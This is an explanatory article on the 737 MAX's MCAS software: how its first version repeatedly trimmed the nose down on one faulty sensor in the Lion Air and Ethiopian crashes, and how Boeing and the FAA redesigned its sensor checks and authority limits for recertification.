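# The redesign of MCAS and the recertification of the Boeing 737 MAX

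## What was MCAS, and how could its first version overpower the pilots?

The Boeing 737 MAX is the fourth generation of the 737, a single-aisle airliner that dates from 1967. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the first MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft then crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading. Aviation authorities grounded the MAX worldwide. Boeing rewrote the software, and the FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020.

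According to the FAA, MCAS overpowered the pilots by moving the tail several times, with each movement adding to the last.

### Elevator, stabilizer and trim

Angle of attack (AOA) is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It differs from how high the nose points, because a sinking aircraft can have its nose level and still meet the air at a steep angle. Lift increases with the angle of attack up to a limit. Beyond that limit, the air no longer follows the wing's upper surface, lift drops, and the wing stalls. The 737 measures the angle with two small vanes, one on each side of the nose, that swing into line with the airflow.

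The horizontal tail controls an aircraft's pitch. The elevators are hinged panels at its rear edge, which the pilot moves with the control column. Pulling the column back raises the nose. The whole horizontal tail surface, called the stabilizer, also tilts slowly, driven by an electric motor. An aircraft's balance shifts as it speeds up or burns fuel, and the pilot would have to keep pushing or pulling on the column to compensate. To avoid this, the pilot trims the aircraft by tilting the stabilizer until the aircraft holds its pitch with no force on the column. Pilots trim with thumb switches on the control wheel or, if the motor has no power, by turning a large wheel between the seats.

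A badly tilted stabilizer can overpower a fully pulled column because the elevator is only the rear part of the horizontal tail. Tilting the stabilizer changes the angle at which the entire tail meets the air, while deflecting the elevator only bends the flow at the back. Cancelling a few degrees of stabilizer can therefore take a lot of elevator, and the elevator can only move so far. The pilot may run out of strength before it reaches that limit, since the column gets heavier with airspeed (on the 737, a "feel" computer adds this resistance on purpose). The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that when Indonesian investigators tested this in a simulator, the column became too heavy to move after two MCAS activations that the pilot did nothing to counter. The committee's Democratic staff wrote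 the report after an 18-month investigation.

The stabilizer also can't move far in the nose-down direction. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian transport safety committee's final report on the first crash, gives its range as 4.2 degrees from level nose-down and 12.9 degrees nose-up.

### Why Boeing added MCAS

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus A320 and chose to put new engines on the existing 737 rather than design a new aircraft. The new engines were bigger, and the engines on the previous generation, the 737 NG, already hung just 17 inches above the ground. So Boeing mounted the new ones higher and farther forward.

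That changed how the aircraft handled at high angles of attack. As a pilot pulls toward a stall, the column should resist more and more, because the increasing force warns the pilot. On the MAX, the air acting on the larger, more forward engines helped push the nose up, so the resistance decreased. The FAA's summary of its post-accident review (2020) said the column felt lighter than the regulations allow near a stall and in hard maneuvering. Airliners seldom encounter these conditions in normal service, but test pilots have to fly in them. One required maneuver is the wind-up turn, in which the pilot tightens a banked turn at high speed so that the angle of attack increases steadily.

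The FAA listed five sections of its airworthiness code for large aircraft that require this heavier pull. The House committee singled out section 25.203, on stall characteristics. Boeing first considered small metal vanes on the wings to smooth out the handling, found them unsatisfactory, and turned to software. MCAS tilted the stabilizer nose-down at high angle of attack, so that a pilot had to pull harder to hold the turn, as the code required. Boeing built the function into the Speed Trim System, an older automatic feature of the 737 that adjusts the stabilizer as airspeed changes.

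Flight tests by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) found that the 737 MAX is stable without MCAS. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) says the aircraft needs MCAS to comply fully with the rules on stalls and pitch control, but pilots can fly and land it safely if the function is lost. People often describe MCAS as keeping an unstable aircraft in the air, and the House committee quoted Greg Travis, a software engineer and private pilot, who called the MAX "dynamically unstable". EASA's flight tests are much better evidence. Losing MCAS makes the control column a little too light in rare conditions, which is less dangerous than having MCAS run when it shouldn't and angle the tail the wrong way.

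### The first control law

The version in service in 2018 worked as follows, on the accounts of the FAA and KNKT.

1. MCAS could act only in manual flight, with the autopilot off, and only with the flaps up. (Flaps are the panels that pilots extend from the wings for takeoff and landing.) On a hand-flown departure this meant that MCAS became available as soon as the crew retracted the flaps.
2. One of the aircraft's two flight control computers ran the function, and the two took turns from flight to flight. The computer in charge used the AOA value from the vane on its own side. It made no comparison with the other vane.
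3. When that value passed a threshold, which varied with airspeed, the computer drove the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27 degrees a second. The size of the movement depended on airspeed and angle of attack, up to a maximum of 2.5 degrees at low speed.
4. Once the angle of attack had fallen far enough, the computer moved the stabilizer back to where it had started, and MCAS was ready for the next time.
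5. If a pilot pressed the trim switch, MCAS stopped at once. When the pilot let go, the control law reset. Five seconds later, if the AOA value was still high, a new nose-down command began.

With a working sensor, this sequence is fairly harmless. The pilot ends the maneuver, the angle of attack drops, and step 4 reverses the trim. With a vane stuck at a high value, step 4 never happens and the aircraft stays in step 5. Each time the pilot did the natural thing and trimmed the nose back up, however briefly, that correction triggered another nose-down command. A pilot who never touched the trim switch would have met only one.

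Each command also moved the stabilizer by a set amount from its current position, however far it had already moved. Suppose the stabilizer starts level, MCAS moves it 2.5 degrees nose-down, and the pilot trims back 1.5 degrees before releasing the switches. The stabilizer is now one degree nose-down. After a second such round it is two degrees nose-down, and the third command drives it to the end of its 4.2-degree range. These figures are only illustrative, but the FAA described this mechanism. KNKT explained that Boeing had assumed crews would use the switches to return the aircraft completely to neutral trim every time, which would have prevented the movements from accumulating.

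Two other design details made MCAS harder to counter. With flaps up, the pilots' trim switches run the motor at the slower of their two speeds, but MCAS used the faster speed, which the Speed Trim System uses only with flaps down. Also, on every 737, pulling the column back trips a switch that blocks nose-down trim. MCAS was designed to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing modified the switching to disable this block while MCAS was active. Pilots who expected pulling back to stop the trim, as it would on an older 737, found that it did not.

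### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

During development, Boeing increased MCAS's authority, the distance it could move the stabilizer, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took the lower figure from a Boeing requirements document of July 2015 and the higher one from a revision dated March 30, 2016.

Boeing made the change so that MCAS could also work at low speed. It had first designed MCAS for high-speed wind-up turns, and that early version acted only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high. Test pilots then found that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed, and Boeing extended MCAS to cover that case. Control surfaces produce less force at low speed, so the stabilizer had to move farther to have the same effect. KNKT's list of inputs to the version that went into service does not include g-force.

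The FAA noted that a small stabilizer movement at high speed has as much effect as a large one at low speed, so 2.5 degrees in slow flight was not four times as forceful as 0.6 degrees in fast flight. But the stabilizer stays where the motor leaves it. If an aircraft accelerates after a large nose-down movement at low speed, the full tilt remains at higher speed, where each degree has more effect. The extension also brought MCAS into the speeds at which airliners climb after takeoff, and a single vane could trigger it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, described the change as one from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

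The redesign was poorly communicated. Boeing told the House committee that it had informed the FAA of the wider operating range many times, and that FAA staff had seen the new version in flight tests. The international panel found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the low-speed extension. A few hours after Boeing's managers approved the redesign, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to leave MCAS out of the flight crew manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about it.

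### What Boeing assumed about pilots

In certification, the severity of a possible failure determines how much protection a designer must build against it. Boeing rated an MCAS malfunction as less than "hazardous", which spared the system a more rigorous analysis, and assumed that crews would respond correctly within three seconds, according to the Indonesian findings reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). That assumption also reduced the size of the failure that Boeing studied. MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.27 degrees a second, or 0.81 degrees in three seconds, about a third of a full command. Boeing's engineers considered exactly that movement, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). Because of the low rating, Boeing did not test the full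 2.5 degrees or a series of false activations in a simulator, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

Boeing had reason to doubt that pilots would respond within three seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a runaway stabilizer during a wind-up turn, which is long enough for MCAS to complete a 2.5-degree command. The pilot found the outcome "catastrophic" because the aircraft picked up too much speed. The engineer who reported this asked colleagues whether they should raise the hazard rating, since not every pilot would recognize the problem quickly enough. They kept it at "hazardous" for that maneuver, counting on training and teamwork. Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House committee found no evidence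 that anyone passed it to the FAA.

In December 2015, one engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single AOA sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot found MCAS working against his attempts to trim, a colleague wrote that he did not think it was a safety matter, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim". Participants in a review meeting that month concluded that false sensor data did not require a redesign. Boeing later told the FAA that its engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated false activations and judged them "no worse than single unintended MCAS activation". That holds only if the crew fully reverses each MCAS command before the next one. If a busy pilot presses the trim switch only briefly, the mistrim can build up. John Hamilton, then chief engineer of Boeing's commercial aircraft division, conceded to Congress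 in October 2019 that the crews had not trimmed out the MCAS inputs as Boeing had assumed they would, and that the aircraft went into a dive.

### The two accidents

On October 28, 2018, mechanics fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX with a replacement left AOA sensor that a Florida repair shop had miscalibrated. On the next flight MCAS activated falsely, but the crew switched off the stabilizer motor and continued to their destination. The aircraft left Jakarta as Flight 610 on October 29. The same fault set off the stick shaker, which rattles the column to warn of a stall, and caused conflicting speed and altitude readings. Once the flaps were up, it also set off MCAS. The crew should have seen an AOA DISAGREE message, which warns that the two sensors' readings differ, but a software error had tied it to an optional display that Lion Air had not bought. MCAS activated more than 20 times in roughly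 six minutes before the aircraft hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On November 7 the FAA told crews in an emergency directive to treat such an event as a runaway stabilizer and switch off the motor.

Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on March 10, 2019. Ten seconds after the nose lifted, the left AOA reading went wrong and the stick shaker started, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. The NTSB, the US accident investigation board, concluded that the vane had broken off after hitting something, most likely a bird. MCAS activated four times. The crew left the engines at takeoff thrust, the aircraft kept accelerating, and eventually neither the column nor the electric trim could hold the nose up. On the MAX, either of the two trim cutout switches cuts all power to the trim motor, so a crew that stopped MCAS this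 way lost electric trim as well and could trim only with the hand wheel. The aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board.

Whether the pilots could have saved Flight 302 is still in dispute. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reproduces the Ethiopian investigators' finding that the probable cause was repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* quotes the NTSB's comments that a crew who followed the procedures of the day could have recovered. Both may well be true. A crew did recover the day before the Lion Air crash, and the FAA at first took this as evidence that an average crew could handle the failure. But EASA found that the many simultaneous alerts in both accidents had made it harder for the crews to identify the cause and act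 in time. Only one of the three crews survived the failure, which makes the design unsafe regardless of what the other two should have done.

### The FAA's seven issues

The FAA came to share that view. In its review, it listed seven safety issues that Boeing had to resolve before the MAX could return to service, and it twice demanded that safety not depend on how quickly a crew carries out an emergency procedure. The sixth issue played no part in either accident. Boeing and the FAA found it when they re-examined the safety analysis.

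| | Problem | Required outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | False data from one AOA sensor activated MCAS | A failed sensor does not trigger MCAS or prevent safe flight and landing |
| 2 | Releasing the trim switch reset MCAS, which led to repeated commands | MCAS gives a single nose-down command when it activates |
| 3 | Commands added up to a mistrim that the elevator alone could not counter | After a false activation, the crew can still control the aircraft with basic piloting techniques |
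| 4 | Crews could not manage the stabilizer movement and the many cockpit effects of one failed sensor | Safe flight does not depend on how promptly the crew performs an emergency procedure |
| 5 | The AOA DISAGREE message worked only on aircraft with an optional display | The message appears on any MAX whose sensors disagree |
| 6 | An extremely unlikely computer fault could also drive the stabilizer away and require timely pilot action | Safe flight and landing do not depend on how promptly the crew performs an emergency procedure |
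| 7 | A repair shop miscalibrated a sensor, and nobody detected the error | Repair instructions ensure correct calibration |

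## How does the revised MCAS decide whether to trust its sensors?

To solve the first problem on the FAA's list, Boeing sent the readings of both AOA vanes to both flight control computers, whereas the old software had used one vane at a time. If the two readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the computers shut MCAS off for the rest of the flight. If the difference is smaller, they work out a single value from the two for MCAS to use. However, when the electronics detect that one sensor has failed, MCAS keeps running on the other.

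### From the vane to the computers

As the air turns a vane, an electrical circuit inside the sensor measures its angle and sends the measurement to an air data inertial reference unit, which also supplies airspeed and altitude. The aircraft has one unit for the left vane and one for the right, and each sends its AOA value to both flight control computers. The families of the Flight 302 victims asked whether this made the two inputs truly redundant. In *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), the order that made the redesign compulsory, the FAA replied that the left value does not pass through the left computer to reach the right one, and that the failure of one sensor does not affect the other.

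The air data unit labels each value as valid or not, but it can only check the circuit. If a wire breaks or shorts, the unit detects the fault and stops labelling the data valid. The FAA calls this a "detected failed" sensor. If the vane is bent, the circuit still accurately measures the vane's angle, but that angle doesn't match the airflow. The unit passes the value on with a valid label, and the FAA calls the result "valid erroneous" data. Both accidents began with such data. A vane that breaks off is particularly bad because a counterweight inside the sensor then drops and turns it to a high reading, which is the direction that triggers MCAS.

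The circuit check also fails to detect miscalibration. Xtra Aerospace, the shop that miscalibrated the Lion Air sensor, used a test instrument with a switch marked REL/ABS. According to the Indonesian findings reproduced by the FAA, the shop should have had a written procedure for positioning that switch. Medcom.id, an Indonesian news site, reported that the installation test in Denpasar also missed the error, though investigators could not establish that the mechanics had performed the test properly. The manufacturer's repair manual now ends with a separate, simpler electrical check that can expose a mistake in setting up the more sophisticated equipment. Before each grounded MAX returned to service, its operator also had to hold both vanes at known angles in a fixture and compare the readings.

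### The split vane monitor

Better calibration can't prevent bird strikes, so the software also needs a way to detect false values that are labeled valid. The new check, which Boeing called the split vane monitor, compares the two valid AOA values. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a specified time (the FAA does not give the length), the computers disable MCAS and the rest of the Speed Trim System, and keep them off even if the vanes later agree.

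When MCAS shuts down, a general caution light comes on, along with a light labelled SPEED TRIM FAIL on the overhead panel. The crew does not need to respond and can still trim the aircraft with the thumb switches. Mechanics must repair the fault before the next flight.

The monitor starts working once the flaps are up, the only time MCAS can act. Several commenters on the FAA's draft order wanted the sensors compared before takeoff. The FAA answered that wind moves the vanes of a parked aircraft, so a difference between them on the ground is weak evidence of a fault. It relies instead on the pilots' walk-around inspection, which could find a damaged vane but not a miscalibrated sensor, because a miscalibrated sensor looks normal from outside.

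A tighter limit would shut MCAS off on flights with nothing wrong, because two healthy vanes seldom agree exactly. Each sensor has mechanical and electrical tolerances, and the air flows differently past the two sides of the nose when, for example, the aircraft slips sideways. The FAA says Boeing based the 5.5-degree limit on those two effects. A looser limit would let larger errors through.

In both accidents, the sensor readings differed by far more than the limit. On the first flight after mechanics fitted the replacement sensor to the Lion Air aircraft, the flight data recorder showed a difference of 21 degrees from early in the takeoff roll, nearly four times the limit. On Flight 302, the left value reached 74.5 degrees, according to the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020). (The FAA asked this board of specialists, some from NASA and the US Air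 Force, to examine the redesign independently.) If the right vane was anywhere between 0 and 15 degrees, the two differed by more than ten times the limit.

The monitor acts only after a set time, but in these two cases another new condition would have kept MCAS from moving the stabilizer before then. MCAS now activates only if the AOA value rises from below the activation threshold to above it after the flaps are up and while a pilot is flying by hand. Both false readings were already high when the crews retracted the flaps, so neither would have met this condition.

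### Middle value select

When the two sensors differ by less than 5.5 degrees, the computers combine their readings into one value using a rule called middle value select. They compare the left value, the right value and their own previous result, which starts at zero, and keep the middle one.

Suppose the left vane reads a steady 3 degrees too high and the right vane is correct. The figures below are only illustrative.

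| Moment | Left vane | Right vane | Previous result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level flight, first calculation | 7 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Pilot pulls up | 13 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Pilot eases off slightly | 11 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Pilot returns to level flight | 7 | 4 | 10 | 7 |

The result follows the lower vane as the angle of attack rises and the higher vane as it falls. It stays the same while it is between the two readings. If the left vane reads high, MCAS starts at the correct angle of attack and resets about 3 degrees late. If the left vane read 3 degrees too low, MCAS would start 3 degrees late, and the column would feel too light for slightly longer. As long as one vane is correct, an error in the other can delay MCAS but can't make it start early. A late start is safer than an early one because a false activation is more dangerous than a missing one.

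One commenter correctly objected that MCAS could still be using readings up to 5.5 degrees apart. The FAA replied that it had tested the software with the vanes offset by that much and found it safe. The FAA's advisory board also tested a 5.4-degree disagreement, just inside the limit, in Boeing's engineering simulator.

Boeing added the rule mainly to deal with a vane that oscillates. Suppose the right vane holds steady at 4 degrees while the left one swings between 2 and 6. The difference never exceeds 2 degrees, so the monitor does not react. An average of the two would swing between 3 and 5, but the middle value, starting from 4, stays at 4. The revised MCAS can act again once the angle of attack has fallen well below the threshold and risen past it. Without the rule, an oscillating vane could therefore produce readings that look like a series of separate pull-ups, each triggering its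 own nose-down command.

Another commenter worried that the rule might diverge, drifting further and further from the truth, or cause an oscillation. Divergence is impossible, because the middle of the three numbers always lies between the two vane readings or equals one of them. Oscillation is harder to rule out. The rule can hold its old value while the readings change, and this kind of slack in a feedback loop can make a system oscillate. Whether it does also depends on how the aircraft responds, so arithmetic alone can't settle the question. The FAA tested the software with an oscillating input and found neither problem.

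The rule may also help if a bird breaks off a vane after the flaps are up, when the false reading could cross the threshold. If the right vane's reading and the previous result are both 4 degrees and the left vane's reading jumps to 74.5, the middle value is still 4. But the FAA describes the rule only for readings within the monitor's limit, so it is less clear what MCAS receives just before the monitor shuts it off.

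### When MCAS runs on one sensor

The monitor and the middle value rule both need two valid values. A detected electrical failure leaves only one, so the computers drop both checks, and MCAS and speed trim keep running on the remaining vane until the end of the flight. The SPEED TRIM FAIL light indicates that MCAS has lost its cross-check only when the crew calls up stored cautions during the descent, so the pilots may fly most of the way without that warning.

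The FAA's outline of the redesign obscures this by saying that the new control laws "now require inputs from both AOA sensors in order to activate MCAS". Critics including the British Airline Pilots' Association and the Turkish aviation authority wanted MCAS to shut off after any sensor failure, and the FAA explains the exception in its reply to them later in the same document.

The agency gave two reasons for accepting it. First, MCAS would misfire only if the second sensor failed independently on the same flight, in a way the electronics can't detect. The FAA considers that combination extremely improbable, which in certification means nobody expects it to happen in the life of the whole fleet. Second, if it did happen, MCAS would give one nose-down command of at most 2.5 degrees, which the pilots could counter with the column, the trim switches or both. FAA engineers and pilots analyzed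 and tested this case.

Whether MCAS can activate falsely depends on the order of the failures. If a bird breaks one vane first, the monitor shuts MCAS off, and nothing that later happens to the other vane can activate it. If a wire fails first and a bird then hits the remaining vane, MCAS can activate falsely once.

There is a sensible argument for treating the two kinds of failure differently. A detected failure identifies the bad sensor, which leaves no particular reason to doubt the other one. Shutting down would also deprive the pilots of the ordinary speed trim function, which is useful in normal manual flight, whereas they should almost never need MCAS. Still, the FAA's improbability estimate depends on the two failures being independent, and the critics' alternative was hardly dangerous, since the FAA itself maintains that the aircraft is safe with MCAS off. The exception looks acceptable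 much more because Boeing limited what a false activation can do than because one vane is trustworthy.

### Why a disagreement means switching off

If one vane reads 5 degrees and the other 26, the difference shows that something is wrong but not which vane is at fault. With a third reading of 6, the computers could discard the 26 and carry on. The families of the Flight 302 victims, the British pilots and many other commenters asked for a third source for this reason.

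The FAA answered that a system has to survive a single failure only if the aircraft needs it for safe flight and landing. A system the aircraft can do without may stop working after a failure. In that case, a comparison of the two vanes only has to detect that they disagree, not establish the true angle of attack.

The aircraft often has more evidence than the two sensor readings. An airliner climbing away from a runway does not have an angle of attack of 74.5 degrees, and on Flight 302 the recorder showed the left vane's heater failing as its reading jumped. The Turkish authority and Ethiopian Airlines, among others, suggested that the computers use such clues to reject a bad sensor. They also proposed checking whether the sensors disagree at 90 knots during the takeoff roll, when the airflow has lined up the vanes but the pilots can still stop. The FAA replied that its rules do not require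 this and that the existing heater warnings and checklists suffice.

That reply is adequate for MCAS, since the monitor would have shut it off in both accidents anyway. But a bad AOA value also corrupts airspeed and altitude readings and can set off the stick shaker, and shutting off MCAS doesn't fix those problems. A check at 90 knots could have kept the Lion Air aircraft on the ground, because its 21-degree error was present from early in the takeoff roll, but it could not have helped Flight 302, whose vane failed in the air.

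Other commenters wanted each computer to keep using a single vane, with the pilots switching to the other computer if something went wrong. The FAA rejected this because it would remove the comparison between vanes, let one bad vane trigger MCAS again, and make safety depend on how fast the pilots reacted.

### Is the aircraft safe with MCAS off?

The arrangement depends on the aircraft being safe to fly without MCAS, and several sets of tests suggest that it is. EASA's test flights found the aircraft stable without MCAS, and they carry particular weight because they came from outside the FAA, which had certified the first version. The FAA's own certification flights confirmed that the aircraft can continue and land safely after a complete failure of speed trim and MCAS. The aircraft also met the stall rules with the system on and off, in separate tests of how clearly it signals a stall and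 how it behaves in one.

The FAA's Flight Standardization Board, which decides what training pilots need for a new model, approached the question differently. In simulators of the MAX and of the older 737-800, its pilots flew a set of maneuvers with MCAS working and again with it failed:

- approaches to a stall at low, medium and high altitude, with recovery
- recoveries from steep banks with the nose far too high or too low
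- escapes from wind shear and from rising ground
- checks of pitch stability at low speed with flaps up and under high maneuvering loads

In the simulator, the board found no difference in handling between the MAX and the older 737, even with MCAS failed. This is weaker evidence than the flights, because a simulator reproduces only the aerodynamics engineers have put into it. The board also used an early version of the new software, but that hardly matters for judging how the aircraft flies with MCAS off.

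Without MCAS, the pilot can still lower the nose by pushing the column forward. The pilot also has other cues that a stall is near, including colored bands on the airspeed display, a pitch limit marker and the stick shaker.

Those cues are less reassuring when MCAS is off because of a bad vane. The same vane can falsely trigger the stick shaker and distort the airspeed reading on one side, so the pilot loses some of the natural feel of the column just when other warnings have become unreliable. Tests that only switch MCAS off do not cover this combination. The FAA and Boeing also tested airline crews in a simulator with the whole failure, including a vane with a 40-degree error and a vane sheared off just after the nose lifted for takeoff. The FAA concluded that a properly trained crew could manage the workload without exceptional skill.

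### Why the FAA and Boeing kept MCAS

Removing MCAS seems natural if the MAX flies safely without it, but if the plane needs MCAS, two sensors seem too few, because a disagreement between them can only switch it off. Several commenters made one of these arguments, and the families of the Flight 302 victims questioned both the basic design and whether MCAS would be available after a failure.

The FAA answers that its code sets two standards. An aircraft with everything working must meet every handling rule, and designers may use automatic systems such as MCAS to achieve this. After a failure, the aircraft must be able to continue safely and land. The FAA compares this to a twin-engine airliner, which must meet all the rules with both engines running but only has to fly on safely if one fails.

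The FAA's answer is consistent, but the agency has been less clear about which rules require MCAS. Its summary lists five, including two on stalls, but then says the aircraft's basic stall characteristics comply without MCAS. The FAA's directive, published the same week, lists three rules on column force and neither of the stall rules. EASA includes the rules on stall demonstration among the reasons for having MCAS. Neither agency found the aircraft dangerous in a stall with MCAS off. Most likely, the aircraft stalls acceptably without MCAS, but the column forces as it approaches a stall fall short of the rules.

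The FAA's reply establishes that the MAX can't legally do without MCAS or something equivalent, and the FAA says Boeing has proposed no comparable replacement. But the agency offers little direct evidence that passengers are safer with MCAS than without it. The standardization board's pilots noticed no difference in handling, which suggests that the benefit is small. A critic could reasonably have preferred an exemption from the column-force rules to more software. But the increasing pull exists to warn a distracted pilot, and test pilots concentrating on a planned maneuver are the least likely to need that warning. With the first version of MCAS, the small benefit was plainly not worth the risk. The revised version is much easier to defend because a bad vane now normally makes it stop.

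### The AOA DISAGREE alert

A separate message, AOA DISAGREE, appears on both pilots' main flight displays when the two vanes' values differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 continuous seconds. The display software produces this message, while the flight control computers run the split vane monitor. Because the monitor and the message have different limits, a lasting 7-degree difference with flaps up shuts MCAS off and lights SPEED TRIM FAIL without displaying AOA DISAGREE. The Lion Air sensor's 21-degree error would have triggered both the monitor and the message.

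The message was standard on the previous generation of the 737, and Boeing intended it to be standard on the MAX but mistakenly tied it to an optional dial that shows the angle of attack. According to the FAA, nobody identified the mistake until after the MAX had entered service. The FAA's advisory board traced it to an error in the written requirements for what the software must do. The board asked Boeing for a full explanation, because a similar mistake could have gone undetected in the new MCAS. Boeing provided the explanation in November 2019, and the board accepted it.

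The corrected software shows the message on every MAX, with or without the dial. It also keeps the message visible below 400 feet until landing, whereas the old software could blank it. The British pilots' association wanted the dial to become standard or free. The FAA declined, saying the airspeed and attitude displays already show a pilot when the aircraft is nearing a stall.

The missing AOA DISAGREE message probably would not have saved Flight 610. It could have pointed the crew toward the faulty vane, and EASA considers that its absence made matters worse. But the message had no effect on MCAS, and a crew who had never heard of MCAS would have had no reason to connect a disagreement between two vanes with a stabilizer that kept moving. Under the revised procedures, pilots who see the message turn to the unreliable airspeed checklist, and by then the software should already have disabled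 MCAS.

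## How is the power of MCAS now limited, and can the pilots always counter it?

Even with Boeing's sensor check, MCAS can act on a false reading in a few cases. A wiring fault could disable one vane and a bird could then hit the other, or both vanes could read too high by a similar amount. *Mid-Value Select (MVS)* (2021), an analysis on satcom.guru by the former Boeing avionics engineer Peter Lemme, describes a case in which the left vane reads 4 degrees too high and the right vane 3. The readings differ by only one degree, so the split vane monitor does not react and MCAS starts too early. The effect then depends on how far MCAS can move the stabilizer.

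The original design relied on the crew to reverse each MCAS command in full. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2021-0039* (2021), the order that let the MAX fly again in Europe, warns that a crew might fail to do this, and that the stabilizer could reach a position that "cannot be fully countered with elevator input". Under the new design, pulling on the column should be enough to counter MCAS. Boeing made it harder for MCAS commands to add up, and limited how far they can move the stabilizer if they do.

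### One command per event

The FAA uses the term "high-AOA event" for the period that begins when the angle of attack (AOA) rises past the MCAS threshold and ends when it has fallen well below that threshold. During each event, MCAS can move the stabilizer nose-down by no more than a set total. The software looks up this limit in a table using the aircraft's Mach number, its speed as a fraction of the speed of sound.

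MCAS can still move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees, and its activation thresholds are unchanged when the sensors work. Boeing even extended the MCAS table to lower speeds, which improves the feel of the column as a slow aircraft approaches a stall. It supported this change with simulation rather than flight tests because only a very light aircraft at low altitude can reach those speeds in a stall, and the FAA considered such a test unsafe.

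Pressing a thumb switch still stops MCAS at once. The main change is that releasing the switch no longer resets the control law, and MCAS no longer waits five seconds afterward. If the angle of attack is still high and rising, MCAS can resume, but only with what remains of the original command. Suppose the table allows 2.5 degrees and the pilot presses the switch after MCAS has moved the stabilizer 1 degree, which takes 3.7 seconds. MCAS can then add at most 1.5 degrees during the rest of the event, however often the pilot interrupts it. If the angle-of-attack reading is stuck, it isn't rising, so MCAS should add nothing.

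Two commenters on the FAA's draft order worried that a single activation would leave MCAS unavailable if the pilots needed it again. The FAA replied that the limit of one activation applies to each event, not the whole flight. Another commenter thought MCAS might move the stabilizer too slowly to help in an abrupt pull-up. The FAA replied that it and Boeing had tested how fast MCAS responds in various flight conditions and found the rate adequate.

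### Returning the stabilizer

When the angle of attack falls, MCAS moves the stabilizer back. The old software moved it toward its starting position, which made sense if the pilot hadn't touched the trim but could otherwise undo a deliberate change.

The new software reverses only the nose-down movement MCAS has commanded since the pilot's last trim input. Suppose the stabilizer starts level and MCAS moves it 1.5 degrees nose-down. The pilot trims back 1 degree, which leaves it half a degree nose-down, and MCAS then moves it down the remaining 1 degree of its command. When the angle of attack falls, MCAS reverses that last degree, and the stabilizer returns to the half-degree setting the pilot chose.

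Boeing also dealt with a switch that can interrupt this return. On a 737, pushing the column forward blocks nose-up trim, just as pulling it back normally blocks nose-down trim. A pilot recovering from a near-stall pushes the column forward when MCAS is due to move the stabilizer nose-up again. The new software accounts for the time the switch blocks the motor and finishes the movement afterwards. Otherwise, some of the nose-down trim could remain after the maneuver.

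A weakness of the rule is that the software treats the position where the pilot stops trimming as the intended one, even if a busy pilot let go too soon.

### The same failure under both laws

Suppose the AOA reading jumps to a high value after the flaps are up and stays there, and the sensor check doesn't detect the error. The stabilizer starts level, the table allows a command of 2.5 degrees, and after each full command the pilot trims back 1 degree and lets go. At 0.27 degrees a second, a full command takes 9.3 seconds. The table below gives positions in degrees nose-down and leaves out the time the pilot spends trimming, which would add a few seconds per round.

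| Time | What happens | Old law | New law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Reading jumps and MCAS starts | 0 | 0 |
| 9.3 s | First command ends | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| | Pilot trims back 1 degree | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 14.3 s | Old law starts a second command | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 23.5 s | Second command ends | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| | Pilot trims back 1 degree | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 28.5 s | Old law starts a third command | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 33.0 s | Stabilizer reaches its nose-down stop | 4.2 | 1.5 |

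Under the old control law, the stabilizer gains 1.5 degrees in each round and reaches the end of its range in just over half a minute. An aircraft trimmed farther nose-up at the start would have about 14 more seconds for every extra 1.5 degrees. *737 MCAS Failure Is an Option* (satcom.guru, 2018), written less than three weeks after the Lion Air crash, estimated about 55 seconds from one such starting position if nobody intervened. That estimate relied on unofficial information and wrongly assumed that MCAS would keep repeating by itself, when each repeat needed a pilot to press and release the trim switch.

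Pilots on the FAA's advisory board tested the old design's repeated MCAS commands. Even though they knew the commands were coming, they found that controlling the aircraft's pitch took considerable attention and repeated use of the trim switch.

Under the new control law, MCAS stops after 9.3 seconds, leaving 1.5 degrees of unwanted nose-down trim. The pilot can hold the nose up with the column or remove the trim with the thumb switch. MCAS reverses its trim only when the angle-of-attack reading falls, so it won't do this if the reading is stuck high. The FAA found that pilots can handle one such activation even if both angle-of-attack vanes fail high at the same moment.

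### Why an oscillating reading needs another limit

If the angle-of-attack reading sticks above the threshold, MCAS acts only once, because that counts as one event. If the reading repeatedly rises above the threshold and falls well below it, each rise counts as a new event and MCAS can act again. This does little lasting harm if the pilot leaves the trim alone, because MCAS reverses each command when the reading falls.

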